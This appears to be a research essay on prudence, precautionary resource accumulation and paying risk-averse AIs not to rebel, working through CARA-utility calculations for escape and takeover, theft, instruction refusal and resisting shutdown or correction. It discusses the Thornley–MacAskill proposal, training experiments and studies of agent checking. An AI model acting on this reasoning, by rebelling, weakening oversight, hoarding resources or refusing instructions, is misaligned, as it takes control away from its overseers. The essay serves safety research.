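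In 1996, the economists Christian Gollier and John Pratt named this property risk vulnerability. An agent is risk vulnerable if any background risk that doesn't raise its average wealth makes it more averse to other, independent risks. With CARA utility, background risk doesn't change this aversion. The agent is prudent and acquires more safe units, but it gambles the same amount as before. Prudence alone therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent will gamble less when its future becomes less certain.

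### Why the extra amount is often small

The precautionary premium can't exceed the worst possible loss, so a background risk that could take at most 60 units from an agent adds at most 60 units to the amount the agent acquires at a fixed effort cost. This increase would hardly matter to an agent that already wants millions of units.

Even this limited response depends on when the agent can acquire resources. If it could replace lost units immediately and with the same effort, it would do better to wait and acquire only what it turned out to need. Precautionary acquisition therefore makes sense only if resources will be harder to get later or would arrive too late. Omohundro's point about rivals applies here, because competition gives an agent a reason to stock up before the opportunity disappears.

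The effect also depends on the kind of risk. Suppose there is a 20% chance that someone will confiscate everything the agent has. Extra units are useless if this happens, so their expected value falls by 20%. The CARA agent with α = 0.01 would acquire 22 fewer units than it would without this threat. If larger holdings also made confiscation more likely, it would acquire fewer still. An operator may therefore weaken an agent's motive to accumulate by limiting how much it can keep, whereas unpredictable changes to its income would strengthen that motive.

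Over many periods, an impatient agent stops accumulating resources once it reaches a target, as Carroll's households do. But an agent that learns by trial and error might not find the right target. Naudé describes a result of Kuriksha's in which agents that had learned to save in a low-wealth environment didn't save optimally in a high-wealth one, and vice versa.

### What could make it large?

As with saving, the premium has no upper limit when the risk has no worst case. The table compares two zero-mean risks for the CARA agent with α = 0.01. The first is normally distributed. In the second, the agent receives a fixed payment and then loses a random amount, drawn from an exponential distribution whose mean equals the payment. Very large losses are more common under the second risk.

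| Standard deviation of either risk | Extra units, normal risk | Extra units, exponential loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12.5 | 19.3 |
| 90 | 40.5 | 140.3 |
| 99 | 49.0 | 361.5 |
| 100 | 50.0 | No limit |

In the last row, the probability of a loss falls with its size exactly as fast as the value of an extra unit rises. Expected marginal utility is therefore infinite, and no reserve is large enough. This result holds only if losses can exceed everything the agent has. If the agent can't lose more than it holds, the largest losses also wipe out any extra units, so those units offer no protection against them.

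Not knowing how large the risk is can have a similar effect. If the CARA agent thinks there is a 1% chance that the standard deviation of its normal risk is 1,000 instead of 100, it acquires about 4,540 extra units instead of 50. Nearly all of this reserve protects against the unlikely case. An agent that could easily rule out that case would need a much smaller reserve.

Long horizons matter most when the agent can't resupply. Suppose it must acquire everything before a project of 100 rounds, each with an independent risk of plus or minus 100, and cares only about what it has left at the end. Under CARA utility, the premiums for each round add up, so the agent acquires 4,338 extra units instead of the 43 it would acquire for a single round. If it could restock easily after every round, it would have little reason to acquire so much in advance.

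An agent may also want to be nearly certain that it has achieved its goal. This can give an agent with a modest goal CARA utility, as in the saving task where each credit bought one attempt at a problem. If each extra unit cuts the remaining chance of failure by about 1%, more resources always help a little, and the agent acquires another 230 units each time the effort needed per unit falls by 90%.

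The reserve an agent needs to be nearly certain of covering a loss depends on how the loss is distributed. For a normally distributed loss with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 100, the agent needs a reserve of 233 to be 99% sure of covering it and 475 to be 99.9999% sure. If the chance of a loss greater than x is instead (100/x)² for any x above 100, the same levels of certainty require reserves of 1,000 and 100,000. Instructing an agent to make failure almost impossible could therefore encourage much more accumulation than instructing it to make failure unlikely.

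### Quiet accumulation and large gambles

These results can be read as showing that prudence strengthens an agent's drive to acquire resources. This would be most concerning in an agent that can accumulate resources safely, without giving up much and without anyone reacting. Such an agent might simply keep unused compute, request a larger budget than it expects to need or delay returning money, and do more of this whenever its future looked less certain.

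The other reading is that prudent agents are usually also risk-averse in resources, which discourages them from gambling for large amounts. In *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, a talk on work that was mostly Carl Shulman's, Salamon accepts that Omohundro's resource drive is general, "but it's sublinear", meaning that doubling an agent's resources less than doubles their value to it.

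Salamon imagines an AI system that could try to escape from human control, with an 80% chance of taking over the universe and a 20% chance of being caught and shut down. It could instead cooperate and receive a reward. Suppose success brings the system a billion units and failure leaves it with one.

| Agent | Smallest sure reward it would accept instead |
|---|---|
| Risk-loving, w³ | 928 million |
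| Linear | 800 million |
| Logarithmic | 16 million |
| CARA, α = 0.01 | 162 |

The CARA agent would still accept 162 units if the prize were a trillion, because almost all of its possible utility comes from the first few hundred units. Its demand is this low because it is risk-averse, not because it is prudent. The w³ agent is also prudent, but it demands more than the linear agent.

Whether an AI system would be risk-averse about resources depends on its goals. Salamon considers a system that wants copies of a particular genome, up to some maximum number. If a trillionth of the universe is enough to reach the maximum, the system prefers a guaranteed trillionth to a 10% chance of the whole universe. If it needs the whole universe, it prefers the gamble. If it wants vastly more copies than the universe could hold, it might risk everything on a tiny chance that unknown physics offers more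 room. Salamon thinks even this system could be fairly risk-averse, because doubling its resources wouldn't double its ability to run physics experiments. These examples show that additional resources could have diminishing value for an AI system, but not that they will for most systems.

Both readings can be true of the same agent. A reserve built for safety can later make gambling more attractive. Suppose an agent with logarithmic utility would stop accumulating resources at 295 units if its future were certain. It would refuse an even chance of gaining 150 or losing 100, because it accepts this bet only when it has more than 300. A background risk of plus or minus 60 leads it to accumulate 307 units, but also raises the threshold for the bet to about 322, so it still refuses. If the background risk then disappears, the threshold falls back to 300, and the agent takes the bet because it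 still has 307 units.

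## What follows if AI agents are trained to be risk-averse in resources?

An AI agent with CARA utility would give up a chance at the whole universe for a few hundred units, so developers might want to create such agents on purpose. The philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose this in *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. But CARA utility also implies prudence, so such an agent would care how certain its income was and might gather more resources if it doubted that people would pay it.

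### A small payment against an uncertain rebellion

The proposal concerns misaligned AIs, which pursue goals that their developers didn't intend. If such an AI openly pursued its goals, the developers would modify it or shut it down, so it has little to lose by trying to escape human control. Thornley and MacAskill suggest paying AIs for their work and letting them spend the money as they like, subject to some vetting. A misaligned AI that rebelled and failed would then lose its pay.

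A risk-neutral AI would be far too expensive to pay off, because one with a 50% chance of taking over the universe would cooperate only in exchange for more than half of it. Thornley and MacAskill therefore recommend training AIs towards the utility function u(w) = 1 − exp(−αw), where w is the AI's net worth in dollars plus the present value of its future pay. This function never exceeds 1, however large w is. They see the training as a backup in case developers fail to give an AI the right goals.

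In their main example, α is 0.01 and the AI has a 50% chance of a successful rebellion, which would bring it an arbitrarily large fortune. A failed rebellion would leave it with nothing. If it cooperates, it expects to receive a payment x with 51% probability and nothing otherwise. The expected utility of rebelling is 0.5, so it cooperates if

0.51(1 − exp(−0.01x)) > 0.5.

This requires x to be above 100 × ln(51), or $393.18, so an offer of $394 is enough. More generally, if the AI thinks payment has probability q and rebellion would succeed with probability p, the offer must exceed

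(1/α) × ln(q/(q − p)).

The required offer falls to $81 if the AI thinks payment is 90% likely, but rises to $622 if it thinks payment is only 50.1% likely. If payment is no more likely than a successful rebellion, no offer is enough.

The $394 is the present value of all the AI's future pay, equivalent to about 10 cents a day at a discount rate of 10% a year. For an AI with α = 0.000001, the offer would have to be 10,000 times larger, or about $1,000 a day, which could still be affordable if the AI's work were valuable enough. Thornley and MacAskill suggest paying tens, hundreds or even thousands of times the minimum, partly because developers might misjudge the AI's risk aversion or its trust in them.

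### An AI can be too risk-averse

A higher α makes rebellion less attractive but makes small, safe thefts more attractive. Thornley and MacAskill warn that an overly risk-averse AI would steal $10 with a 99% chance of success rather than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. An AI would choose the theft if its α were above about 0.072. Their example AI, with α = 0.01, would cooperate.

The margin is small, though. The example AI would still choose a 99% chance of stealing any amount above about $70. Offering it more money barely helps. If it still thought payment was 51% likely, even an unlimited payment would raise this threshold only to about $72. But if it thought the $394 was 90% likely to arrive, the threshold would be $222.

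Thornley and MacAskill make a related point about outsiders who might try to bribe the AI. If the AI thinks its developers are 51% likely to pay it the $394, it won't side with an outsider for a 50% chance of the whole universe. It cares more about how credible an offer is than how large it is.

### Uncertain pay gives the AI a reason to gather more

According to Thornley and MacAskill, one advantage of CARA is that the AI's choices between gambles don't depend on background risk. Adding an independent risk multiplies the average of exp(−αw) by the same factor for every gamble, so the ranking stays the same. Developers can therefore tell which choices to reward without knowing the AI's wealth or what it expects to receive later.

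This is correct, but it applies only when everything at stake is wealth. If the AI weighs an extra dollar against effort, or against spending today, background risk can change the value of that dollar without changing the value of the effort or of today's spending. The implications for gathering resources are inferred from the proposal's numbers and are not part of the proposal.

A 51% chance of $394 is worth $201 on average, but an AI with α = 0.01 values it the same as a sure $69. The $132 difference is the precautionary premium, which under CARA utility equals the amount an agent would give up to remove the risk. An extra dollar is worth 3.7 times as much to the AI as it would be if the AI were certain to receive $201. If the effort of gathering each dollar lowers utility by a constant amount, the AI gathers $132 more in safe resources than it would with a certain $201.

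Suppose the effort cost is such that the AI would stop at $500 if it had no other income.

| Payment the AI expects | Amount it gathers itself |
|---|---|
| None | $500 |
| $394 with 51% probability | $431 |
| $201 for certain | $299 |
| $394 for certain | $106 |

Even a doubtful payment makes the AI gather less than it would with no payment. The $132 is the difference between what it gathers with a doubtful payment and with a certain one of the same average value. Offering a hundred times as much at the same 51% chance of payment would reduce the amount it gathers only from $431 to $429, so raising the payment is again a poor substitute for making it more reliable.

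| Chance of payment | Sure amount worth as much as the $394 offer | Premium with a $394 offer | Smallest offer that prevents rebellion | Premium with that offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | $69 | $132 | $393 | $131 |
| 77% | $141 | $163 | $105 | $11 |
| 90% | $214 | $140 | $81 | $4 |
| 99% | $353 | $37 | $70 | $0.31 |
| 100% | $394 | $0 | $69 | $0 |

If the offer stays at $394 as payment becomes more likely, the premium rises until the probability of payment reaches about 77%, because the AI has a larger expected payment to lose. The premium falls below its starting value only when the probability exceeds about 92%. But the total amount the AI gathers falls throughout, because each increase in reliability makes the payment more valuable to it. If developers instead reduce the offer to the minimum as trust improves, the premium shrinks steadily.

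These figures assume that the AI receives either all of its pay or none. If it thought each day's wage had a separate 51% chance of arriving, good and bad days would mostly cancel out. The premium would then be about 3 cents, and an offer worth about $136 would be enough to prevent rebellion. An AI that expects to miss some payments therefore has much less reason to build a reserve than one that suspects the whole promise is false.

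### What the $132 depends on

The result could disappear if developers succeed in another part of the plan. Thornley and MacAskill argue that falling marginal utility needn't make a richer AI work less hard, and they suggest training AIs to work equally hard whether they have $10 or $1,000. An AI could do this by treating effort as a monetary cost. For example, it might treat the effort of earning $10 as equivalent to losing $6. Doubt about its pay would then multiply the value of both amounts by the same factor, so the doubt wouldn't affect whether the AI does the work.

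But such an AI would also have no natural limit on accumulation. As long as similar work was available, it would gain $4 from each job, however rich it was. Removing the link between wealth and effort therefore removes this limit along with the precautionary response.

The result for saving also needs an extra assumption about when the AI prefers to spend, because Thornley and MacAskill define utility over total wealth, including future pay. Suppose instead that the AI has CARA utility with α = 0.01 over spending in each of two periods, with no interest or discounting. It has $201 now and expects its pay in the second period. If it is certain to receive another $201, it saves nothing. If it has a 51% chance of receiving $394 and otherwise receives nothing, it saves $66, which is half the precautionary premium.

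Choosing a different utility function wouldn't easily remove the prudence. An agent will prefer a fixed payment to an uncertain prize, however large, only if its utility has an upper limit. If the agent is also risk-averse, its marginal utility must then fall towards zero without becoming negative, so the fall has to slow somewhere, and the agent is prudent over that range.

Even a utility function that is quadratic up to $400 and flat above it has this property. An AI with this function would also prefer a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe. If it would stop gathering at $300 without other income, it would gather $196 when it had a 51% chance of receiving $394, but only $99 when it was certain to receive $201, which is about the same expected amount.

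### Training on small gambles

Developers can't safely or affordably train an AI on real chances to take over the world, so they have to train it on small gambles and hope that it makes similar choices when the stakes are enormous. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, including Thornley, 2026) tested whether Qwen3-8B, a small open model, generalizes in this way.

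The training gambles had prizes of up to $100. In the hardest test, the prizes were astronomical quantities of resources, and the model chose between a safer "cooperate" option and a riskier "rebel" option with a higher average payoff.

| Training method | How it works | Rate of choosing "cooperate" |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | The model learns to copy worked risk-averse answers | About 70% |
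| Tie training | The same, but some questions have equally good options | About 70% |
| Direct preference optimisation | The model learns to prefer the risk-averse answer in each pair | 52% |
| Activation steering | Researchers alter the model's internal activity as it answers | 39% |

An earlier abstract of the paper gave a baseline of 2.45% and rates of about 65%, 67% and 46% for the first three methods. With either set of numbers, training on small gambles has a large effect at very high stakes, but even the best versions chose to rebel about a third of the time. Zhang and colleagues say this isn't consistent enough for a reliable failsafe.

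The results also don't show that the models learned CARA utility. In one of the benchmark's medium-stakes questions, the model has $70,000. It can take an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 or a 78% chance of gaining $890,000, and it loses everything if the gamble fails. With α = 0.01, both gains bring utility almost to its upper limit, so the correct choice is the option with the smaller chance of losing everything. A model could answer correctly by minimizing that chance, without any particular attitude to smaller risks.

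Another useful test would be the choice that defines prudence, which is whether to attach a risk to the better or the worse of two equally likely outcomes. If the outcomes are $100 and $50 and the risk is plus or minus $30, an agent with α = 0.01 should be willing to pay about $1.09 to attach the risk to the $100. If all the amounts were ten times larger, it should be willing to pay about $224. A model that had learned only to avoid ruin would have no reason to pay either amount.

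### Training a cautious character

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) described the desired attitude to a model instead of showing it examples of solved gambles. They wrote a "constitution" of first-person statements about risk and resources, including the CARA formula with α = 0.01. They put the constitution in one copy's instructions, then trained a second copy to imitate the first without seeing the constitution. The training questions covered open-ended decisions and excluded the benchmark's format of two options with stated probabilities.

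With the method, two Gemma models learned to match the copies that could see the constitution on the original benchmark, while two Qwen models improved much less on average. But when Dhoot and colleagues changed the format, for example by asking the model to act through a software tool or divide a budget freely, the best Qwen versions made the CARA choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained on the benchmark's own questions. For Gemma, the models trained on those questions did as well or better.

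The Qwen comparison makes character training look better than it should, because it uses the best of 12 versions. It still shows that training on solved gambles can teach a model the format of the examples as well as the attitude to risk. When there was no menu of options, these models often repeated their training template and put the whole budget into the gamble.

Character training could also make a model too cautious. The larger Gemma model turned down, without calculating, every favourable gamble in a set designed to test whether it had learned the right degree of risk aversion. A model that only learns to avoid risk might be prone to the small, safe thefts that Thornley and MacAskill warn about.

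All four models became more likely to say they preferred immediate rewards to larger later ones. If this reflects how they would value pay, deals would be more expensive. At a discount rate of 100% a year, providing a present value of $394 would take about 75 cents a day instead of 10 cents, or a single payment after five years of about $12,600 instead of $633. Greater impatience would also weaken any motive to build a reserve, as it does in Carroll's model.

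Neither experiment involved paying the models. Thornley and MacAskill suggest paying AIs during training, with each payment sized so that the AI's utility from its total pay rises in proportion to its total reward. If α is 0.01 and each reward adds 0.1 to utility, the first reward comes with $10.54, the second with $11.78 and the ninth with $69.31. A CARA agent would then choose the behaviour that earns the highest average reward. But the AI might still learn to pursue the reward and ignore the money.

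### Saving up payments and wanting more

A misaligned AI could save its wages and use them to gain power. Thornley and MacAskill reply that the sums are small, and that AIs will probably hold positions of power anyway, by running companies and advising leaders. They also expect developers to shut down AIs that spend money suspiciously. A very risk-averse AI would also be reluctant to make risky investments, so its wealth would grow slowly.

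The first reply is weaker if developers pay much more than the minimum. Thornley and MacAskill recommend paying each running copy of an AI separately, in case the copies don't care about one another's pay. A million copies earning a thousand times the minimum wage would together receive about $100 million a day. If the copies shared a goal, they could pool this money without making any risky investments. Limits on spending would then matter more than the size of each wage.

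A second concern is that the proposal creates AIs that want resources, when it would be safer to create AIs that don't. Thornley and MacAskill accept that this might be better but doubt that developers can do it, because resources help with almost any goal and training often rewards AIs for gathering them. So they would rather shape the desire than try to remove it.

Dhoot and colleagues found weak support for this approach. After character training, the models' answers to questions about seeking wealth changed little. However, the models only answered written questions and had no opportunity to accumulate anything.

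### Delay, warning signs and distrust of deals

Some critics argue that risk-averse AIs would only postpone a rebellion until it was almost sure to succeed. An AI that is certain to receive $800 would rebel only if its chance of success were above 99.97%, but a sufficiently powerful AI might reach that level. Thornley and MacAskill agree that payment can't restrain an AI that is more confident of winning than of being paid. Before such an AI exists, they hope to pay weaker AIs for help, including research on how to align stronger ones.

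This research would be difficult to buy if people couldn't tell good work from bad. Thornley and MacAskill suggest paying for it later, when people can judge it better, or auditing parts of it in depth. If people never become able to judge it, deferred payment gives the AI little reason to do good work.

Critics also worry that risk aversion would remove warning signs. A weak, risk-neutral AI might attempt a takeover and fail, which could persuade governments to act while the danger was still manageable. When a reader of Forethought's newsletter raised this point, the reply was that an AI could reveal its misalignment in exchange for payment, which would provide similar evidence without the damage. For example, developers could give an AI money, ask it to donate to a particular charity and see whether it spent the money on something else.

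The critics seem right that a failed takeover would be more persuasive, since officials could dismiss a laboratory demonstration more easily. But relying on failed attempts means accepting some chance that one succeeds. Paid disclosure therefore seems preferable if it works, even if each disclosure is less convincing.

Training AI agents to be risk-averse might not work if risk aversion makes a misaligned AI cautious about deals that require it to reveal its goals. Suppose an AI with α = 0.01 values staying unnoticed as much as a sure $100, and would lose this by revealing its goals. It would refuse a 51% chance of $394, which is worth only $69 to it. Even an unlimited payment with the same probability would be worth only about $71. It would accept the $394 offer only if it thought the chance of payment was above about 64%.

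## When would an AI agent pay to reduce a risk?

AI agents can take many of the same precautions as people. Before running a command that could damage a customer's files, an agent can check the command, back up the files, try the command on test data or ask someone who knows the system. Whether a precaution is worthwhile depends on what it changes and whose resources it uses.

### Four kinds of precaution

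| Precaution | What it changes | Who pays, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a command and correcting it | The probability of a loss (self-protection) | The agent, just before acting, usually from the same budget |
| Keeping a backup | The size of a loss (self-insurance) | The agent pays for storage before the loss and for restoring the files after it |
| Running a test | What the agent knows (information) | The agent, before acting, sometimes from a separate budget |
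| Asking a person | What the agent knows (information) | Mostly the person, in time and attention |

A test or a question makes a loss less likely only if the agent then fixes a fault, changes its plan or stops.

An agent that checks a command just before running it usually draws on the same budget that a mistake would reduce, as in Eeckhoudt and Gollier's one-period model. An agent with a separate testing budget is closer to Menegatti's two-period model.

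Some checks use so few resources that prudent and imprudent agents should both run them, because the check doesn't noticeably reduce what the agent has left if the loss still happens. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) studied automatic checks on the commands and edits that language-model agents produce. The simplest checks on commands caught half of all errors without flagging any correct commands. Edits that located text by line number corrupted 99.1% of files after the text had shifted by one line. A tool that first confirmed it had found the intended text made one silent mistake in 8,320 trials.

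Backups usually involve two payments. The agent pays c₀ to keep the backup, and later decides whether to pay c to use it. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) analyses this kind of option for records that an agent might need to reread. If G is the expected loss that using the option would avoid, it is worth keeping when

E[max(G − c, 0)] > c₀.

Suppose a backup costs 2 credits to keep and 5 to restore, and there is a 10% chance of losing the files. If the files are worth 40 credits, the backup is worth 10% of 35, or 3.5 credits, so the agent should keep it. If they are worth 20, the backup is worth only 1.5 credits, which is less than it costs to keep. A risk-averse agent would value the backup more.

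### When a check can change the decision

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, use an example to show that the need to check a memory depends on the action as well as the memory. In the example, an agent remembers a shipping address that a customer gave it 60 days ago. It might reasonably use the address for routine documents, but confirm it before sending something valuable.

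Suppose the address has a 20% chance of being wrong, and a check gives the right answer 90% of the time. If the check confirms the address, the chance that it is wrong falls to 2.7%. If it doesn't, the chance rises to 69%. The average of these two chances, weighted by how often each result occurs, is still 20%, so an agent that would ship the item whatever the check shows gains nothing from checking.

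Now suppose the check costs 1 and refusing to ship costs 10. The best choice depends on the loss from using a wrong address:

| Agent | Ships without checking | Checks first | Refuses without checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | Loss below 20 | Loss of 20 to 320 | Loss above 320 |
| CARA, α = 0.01 | Loss below 19 | Loss of 19 to 147 | Loss above 147 |

Wang and colleagues prove that the risk-neutral agent's choices follow this order whenever the check is imperfect but cheap enough to be worth using for some losses. When the possible loss is very large, the 2.7% chance of error that remains after a good result is too high for the check to be worth using. A perfect check at the same price would be worth using for any loss above 15.

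Extending the calculation to the CARA agent shows that risk aversion can reduce checking. As the potential loss grows, the CARA agent starts checking slightly earlier but stops much earlier, because it gives so much weight to the chance of error that remains after a check. An agent that doesn't check before the most dangerous actions could therefore be very cautious, as long as it refuses to take them.

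Wang and colleagues built a system that uses this reasoning to choose checks. On simulated tool-use tasks, it spent 34% less on checking than a fixed policy with the same information, and neither approved any harmful actions. A policy of checking everything had a harmful-approval rate of 24%, probably because some facts had no reliable check. But the new system approved 44% of actions, compared with 63% when everything was checked.

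### Testing before a deployment

Suppose an agent has 200 credits and is about to deploy a program. If the deployment fails, cleaning up will cost 100 credits. A test would reveal faults that the agent could fix, lowering the chance of failure by 10 percentage points. A risk-neutral agent would pay up to 10 credits for this test, whatever the original chance of failure. The table shows the most that a CARA agent with α = 0.01 would pay.

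| Chance of failure without and with the test | Test paid from the same 200 credits | Test paid earlier, from a separate 200 | Test paid earlier, from a separate 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 0% | 15.9 | 15.9 | 9.9 |
| 30% and 20% | 12.0 | 15.9 | 9.9 |
| 50% and 40% | 9.7 | 15.9 | 9.9 |
| 90% and 80% | 7.0 | 15.9 | 9.9 |

When the test and the clean-up share a budget, the most the agent will pay is

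(1/α) × ln[(1 + pK) / (1 + (p − 0.1)K)],

where p is the chance of failure without the test and K = exp(αL) − 1 for a loss of L. As usual in the one-period model, the price falls as p rises. If the test cost 9 credits, a risk-neutral agent would always buy it. The CARA agent would stop buying it once the chance of failure rose above 58%.

When the agent pays from a separate budget, the initial chance of failure doesn't affect how much it would pay to reduce the risk. Expected utility is linear in probability, so reducing the chance from 90% to 80% is worth as much as reducing it from 10% to zero. The amount depends on how much the agent can spare when it pays, and the agent would pay more than a risk-neutral one only if its earlier budget was above about 151 credits.

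If the agent could move credits freely between the two budgets, it would again pay the amounts in the shared-budget column. A developer who wants more testing of unreliable programs could instead give the agent an allowance that can be spent only on tests, so that using it would not reduce the credits available for other uses.

### Whose loss counts?

So far, the agent has borne the whole loss. If it bears only a tenth of the 100-credit loss but the full price of the test, it will pay at most about 1 credit for the test, at any of the probabilities in the table. A risk-neutral principal would want it to pay up to 10. Limited liability creates a similar problem, because the principal bears any loss beyond the agent's budget.

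The principal could remedy this by making the agent bear more of the loss or by paying nine-tenths of the cost of the test. With that subsidy, the CARA agent would buy the test at a total price of up to roughly 10 credits, because its own stakes would be too small for its risk aversion to matter much. Thornley and MacAskill similarly note in their Forethought paper that hedge funds structure bonuses so that traders who are cautious with their own money take more risk with the fund's, and that developers could design payments to AIs in the same way.

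An agent can also take too many precautions if the burden falls on someone else. For example, it may lose nothing by asking its user a question, even though answering takes the user's time. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an agent ask only when the expected improvement in its decision exceeds the effort required of the user. In tests that included medical diagnosis and flight booking, this rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives.

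A more serious problem arises if the agent counts being shut down or corrected as a loss of its own. The prevention models apply to any loss, including one that the principal wants to be able to impose, so the agent would have a reason to make shutdown or correction less likely. It might do this harmlessly, by doing better work, but it would also have a reason to weaken oversight if that was easier, and greater concern about losses would then make it less safe.

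If failed resistance left the agent worse off than accepting correction, resistance would resemble prevention in the one-period model. A prudent agent would then be less willing to put effort into resisting when correction was likely. But this protection would be fragile, because the agent might be confident of avoiding correction. It would be better if the agent didn't treat correction as a loss.

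### Matching the user's attitude to risk

Even when an agent and its user agree about what counts as a loss, they may disagree about how much risk to take. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) argues that an agent needs to account for its user's attitude to risk as well as the user's goals. It describes two people who value a popular restaurant more than twice as much as a mediocre one and agree that they have a 50% chance of getting a table at the popular one. One takes the chance and the other books the mediocre restaurant. An assistant that knew only the odds and their preferences between the restaurants couldn't choose correctly for both.

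The case for matching is strongest when the agent represents someone, for example by writing emails in their name. Clatterbuck and colleagues call such a system a proxy agent. They also point out that people may care how others pursue goals on their behalf. If a financial adviser gambles a cautious client's savings and wins, the client might still object to the gamble.

Other agents are more like off-the-shelf tools, where developers choose the level of risk and users choose between products. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare these agents to investment portfolios. In one set of hypothetical results for 1970 to 2014, a conservative portfolio earned 8.1% a year with a maximum loss of 14%, while an aggressive one earned 10% a year with a maximum loss of 44%. A user who understands these figures can make an informed choice even if neither portfolio exactly matches their preferences.

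There should also be limits on how closely an agent matches its user's attitude to risk. A self-driving car, for example, shouldn't speed just because its owner likes to. Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that developers share responsibility for the results because they design and often supervise these systems, and so have reason to rule out reckless settings.

I think a proxy agent should match its user's risk attitude by default, but this is harder for precautions than for investments. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe risk sensitivity, at its most general, as sensitivity to variance. Knowing a user's sensitivity to variance isn't enough to predict how much prevention they want. When the program had a 90% chance of failing, a user with the CARA agent's preferences would pay at most 7 credits for the test, which is less than a risk-neutral user would pay. An assistant that assumed all cautious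 users wanted more testing would therefore misjudge what this user wanted. The assistant would also need to know how likely the failure was and which budget the money for the test would come from.

### Preventing or mitigating a catastrophe

A risk-averse AI would care a great deal about catastrophes, and taking over the world might let it prevent them. Thornley and MacAskill argue that such an AI could still prefer to cooperate for a small payment, because it would value mitigating a catastrophe almost as much as preventing one.

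In one example, an AI wants blue paperclips to exist and red ones not to. Its score is the number of blue paperclips minus the number of red ones. It has CARA utility over this score, with α = 0.01, and each dollar it spends adds one point. There is a 20% chance of a catastrophe that creates 2,000 red paperclips.

If the AI rebels, it has a 50% chance of taking over and preventing the catastrophe, so the chance of catastrophe falls to 10%. If it cooperates, the chance stays at 20%, but the AI has a 51% chance of receiving $394 to spend on blue paperclips. The AI cooperates because this leaves a 9.8% chance of a catastrophe without any payment to soften it, which it prefers to the 10% chance if it rebels.

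This is surprising, because the payment only improves the score in a catastrophe from −2,000 to −1,606. But an extra 394 points removes 98% of a CARA agent's disutility (the gap between its utility and the maximum), whatever its starting score. Even $69 would halve the disutility of the catastrophe, which is worth about as much to the agent as halving the probability of the catastrophe.

The same feature of CARA utility lowers the prevention threshold for large losses. Here αL is 20, so in the one-period model the AI spends more than a risk-neutral agent only if the remaining probability of catastrophe is below 5%. If it had to pay from the money it would have during the catastrophe, it would pay at most $69 to reduce the probability from 20% to 10%, while a risk-neutral agent would pay $200. To reduce the probability from 20% to zero, the AI would pay about $1,839 and a risk-neutral agent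 $400. Prevention is therefore worth little to the AI unless it is complete, which makes the argument for cooperation much weaker for an AI that is almost sure it could take over.

The example also assumes that a catastrophe wouldn't interfere with payment. If the AI had only a 49% chance of being able to receive and spend the money in a catastrophe, cooperating would leave a 10.2% chance of a catastrophe in which it couldn't use the money. No payment would then be large enough to make it cooperate.

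Similar reasoning predicts when the AI would refuse an instruction. Suppose obeying multiplies the chance of a severe catastrophe by k, but earns a payment that the AI has probability q of being able to receive and spend if the catastrophe happens. For a large enough payment, the AI obeys if

k(1 − q) < 1.

The agent therefore tolerates a doubling of the risk if q is just above 50%, a tenfold increase if q is just above 90%, and a thousandfold increase only if q is above 99.9%. The size of the payment also matters, because even a guaranteed payment of x dollars can't compensate for multiplying the risk by more than exp(αx). This limit is about 51 for a payment of $394, and a thousandfold increase would require more than $691.

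People might accept a thousandfold increase in a risk if the original risk was tiny and the benefit was large. An AI with these preferences could refuse, or take drastic action to avoid the risk. Thornley and MacAskill therefore advise companies not to combine CARA with an unconstrained goal such as maximising human welfare. They think CARA is better suited to an AI that follows instructions within set limits, because the worst outcomes for that AI would be serious violations of those instructions or limits.

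An AI might also seek control to make the future more predictable. Small actions can have large and unpredictable effects over time, for example by changing which people are born. An AI that cares about how many paperclips eventually exist therefore faces uncertainty even if it cooperates, and controlling the world might reduce that uncertainty.

This turns out to be a weak reason to rebel, because the uncertainty also affects a failed rebellion. Let M be the factor by which it multiplies average disutility in every outcome except a successful takeover. If a takeover would produce 1,000 paperclips, the AI cooperates for a payment of x dollars when

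M(0.49 + 0.51 exp(−αx)) < 0.5M + 0.5 exp(−1,000α).

As M grows, the last term becomes negligible and M cancels from the others, so the necessary payment rises only from $392.95 to $393.18, no matter how large the variance gets.

The cancellation requires cooperation and failed rebellion to be equally unpredictable. With a 51% chance of receiving $394, the AI could switch to rebellion if M were just 0.02% higher for cooperation than for failed rebellion. If payment were 90% likely, M could be about four times as high for cooperation before the AI switched. Reliable payment therefore protects against this problem much better than the original example suggests.

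### How much do agents check in practice?

Tests of current agents show that they sometimes check too little and sometimes too much. In *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) had five language models play a game on a grid. A model had to collect three keys and leave through a door, but could see only nearby squares. It could use energy to see further or to reveal hidden squares. Low energy made its actions more likely to fail, so gathering information used up a resource that also protected it from mistakes.

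| Model | Early information-gathering | Success on small, medium and large grids | Average steps in successful games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Most | 34%, 22%, 30% | 23, 32, 42 |
| GPT-5.2 | Less | 48%, 40%, 26% | 35, 51, 85 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Less | 50%, 28%, 38% | 43, 37, 73 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Less | 48%, 42%, 32% | 31, 55, 53 |
| Qwen3-235B | Very little | 2%, 0%, 0% | 110 on the small grid |

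Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suggest that GPT-5 mini's early spending saved it effort later. This is plausible, but the step counts include only the games each model won, and GPT-5 mini might have won the easier ones. The results also don't show how much information the models should have bought.

Simpler tasks make that calculation possible. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) hid a prize in one of three boxes. Each check multiplied the prize's value by a factor γ below 1. The best policy is to guess once the most likely box has a probability above γ, and otherwise to check that box. A small model, Qwen3-8B, followed this policy in 23% of games without knowing the probabilities and in 94% when given them. The lower figure is partly due to missing information, since nobody could reliably follow the policy without the probabilities. But when the model was given the probabilities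 and its reasoning was turned off, it followed the policy in only 20% of games.

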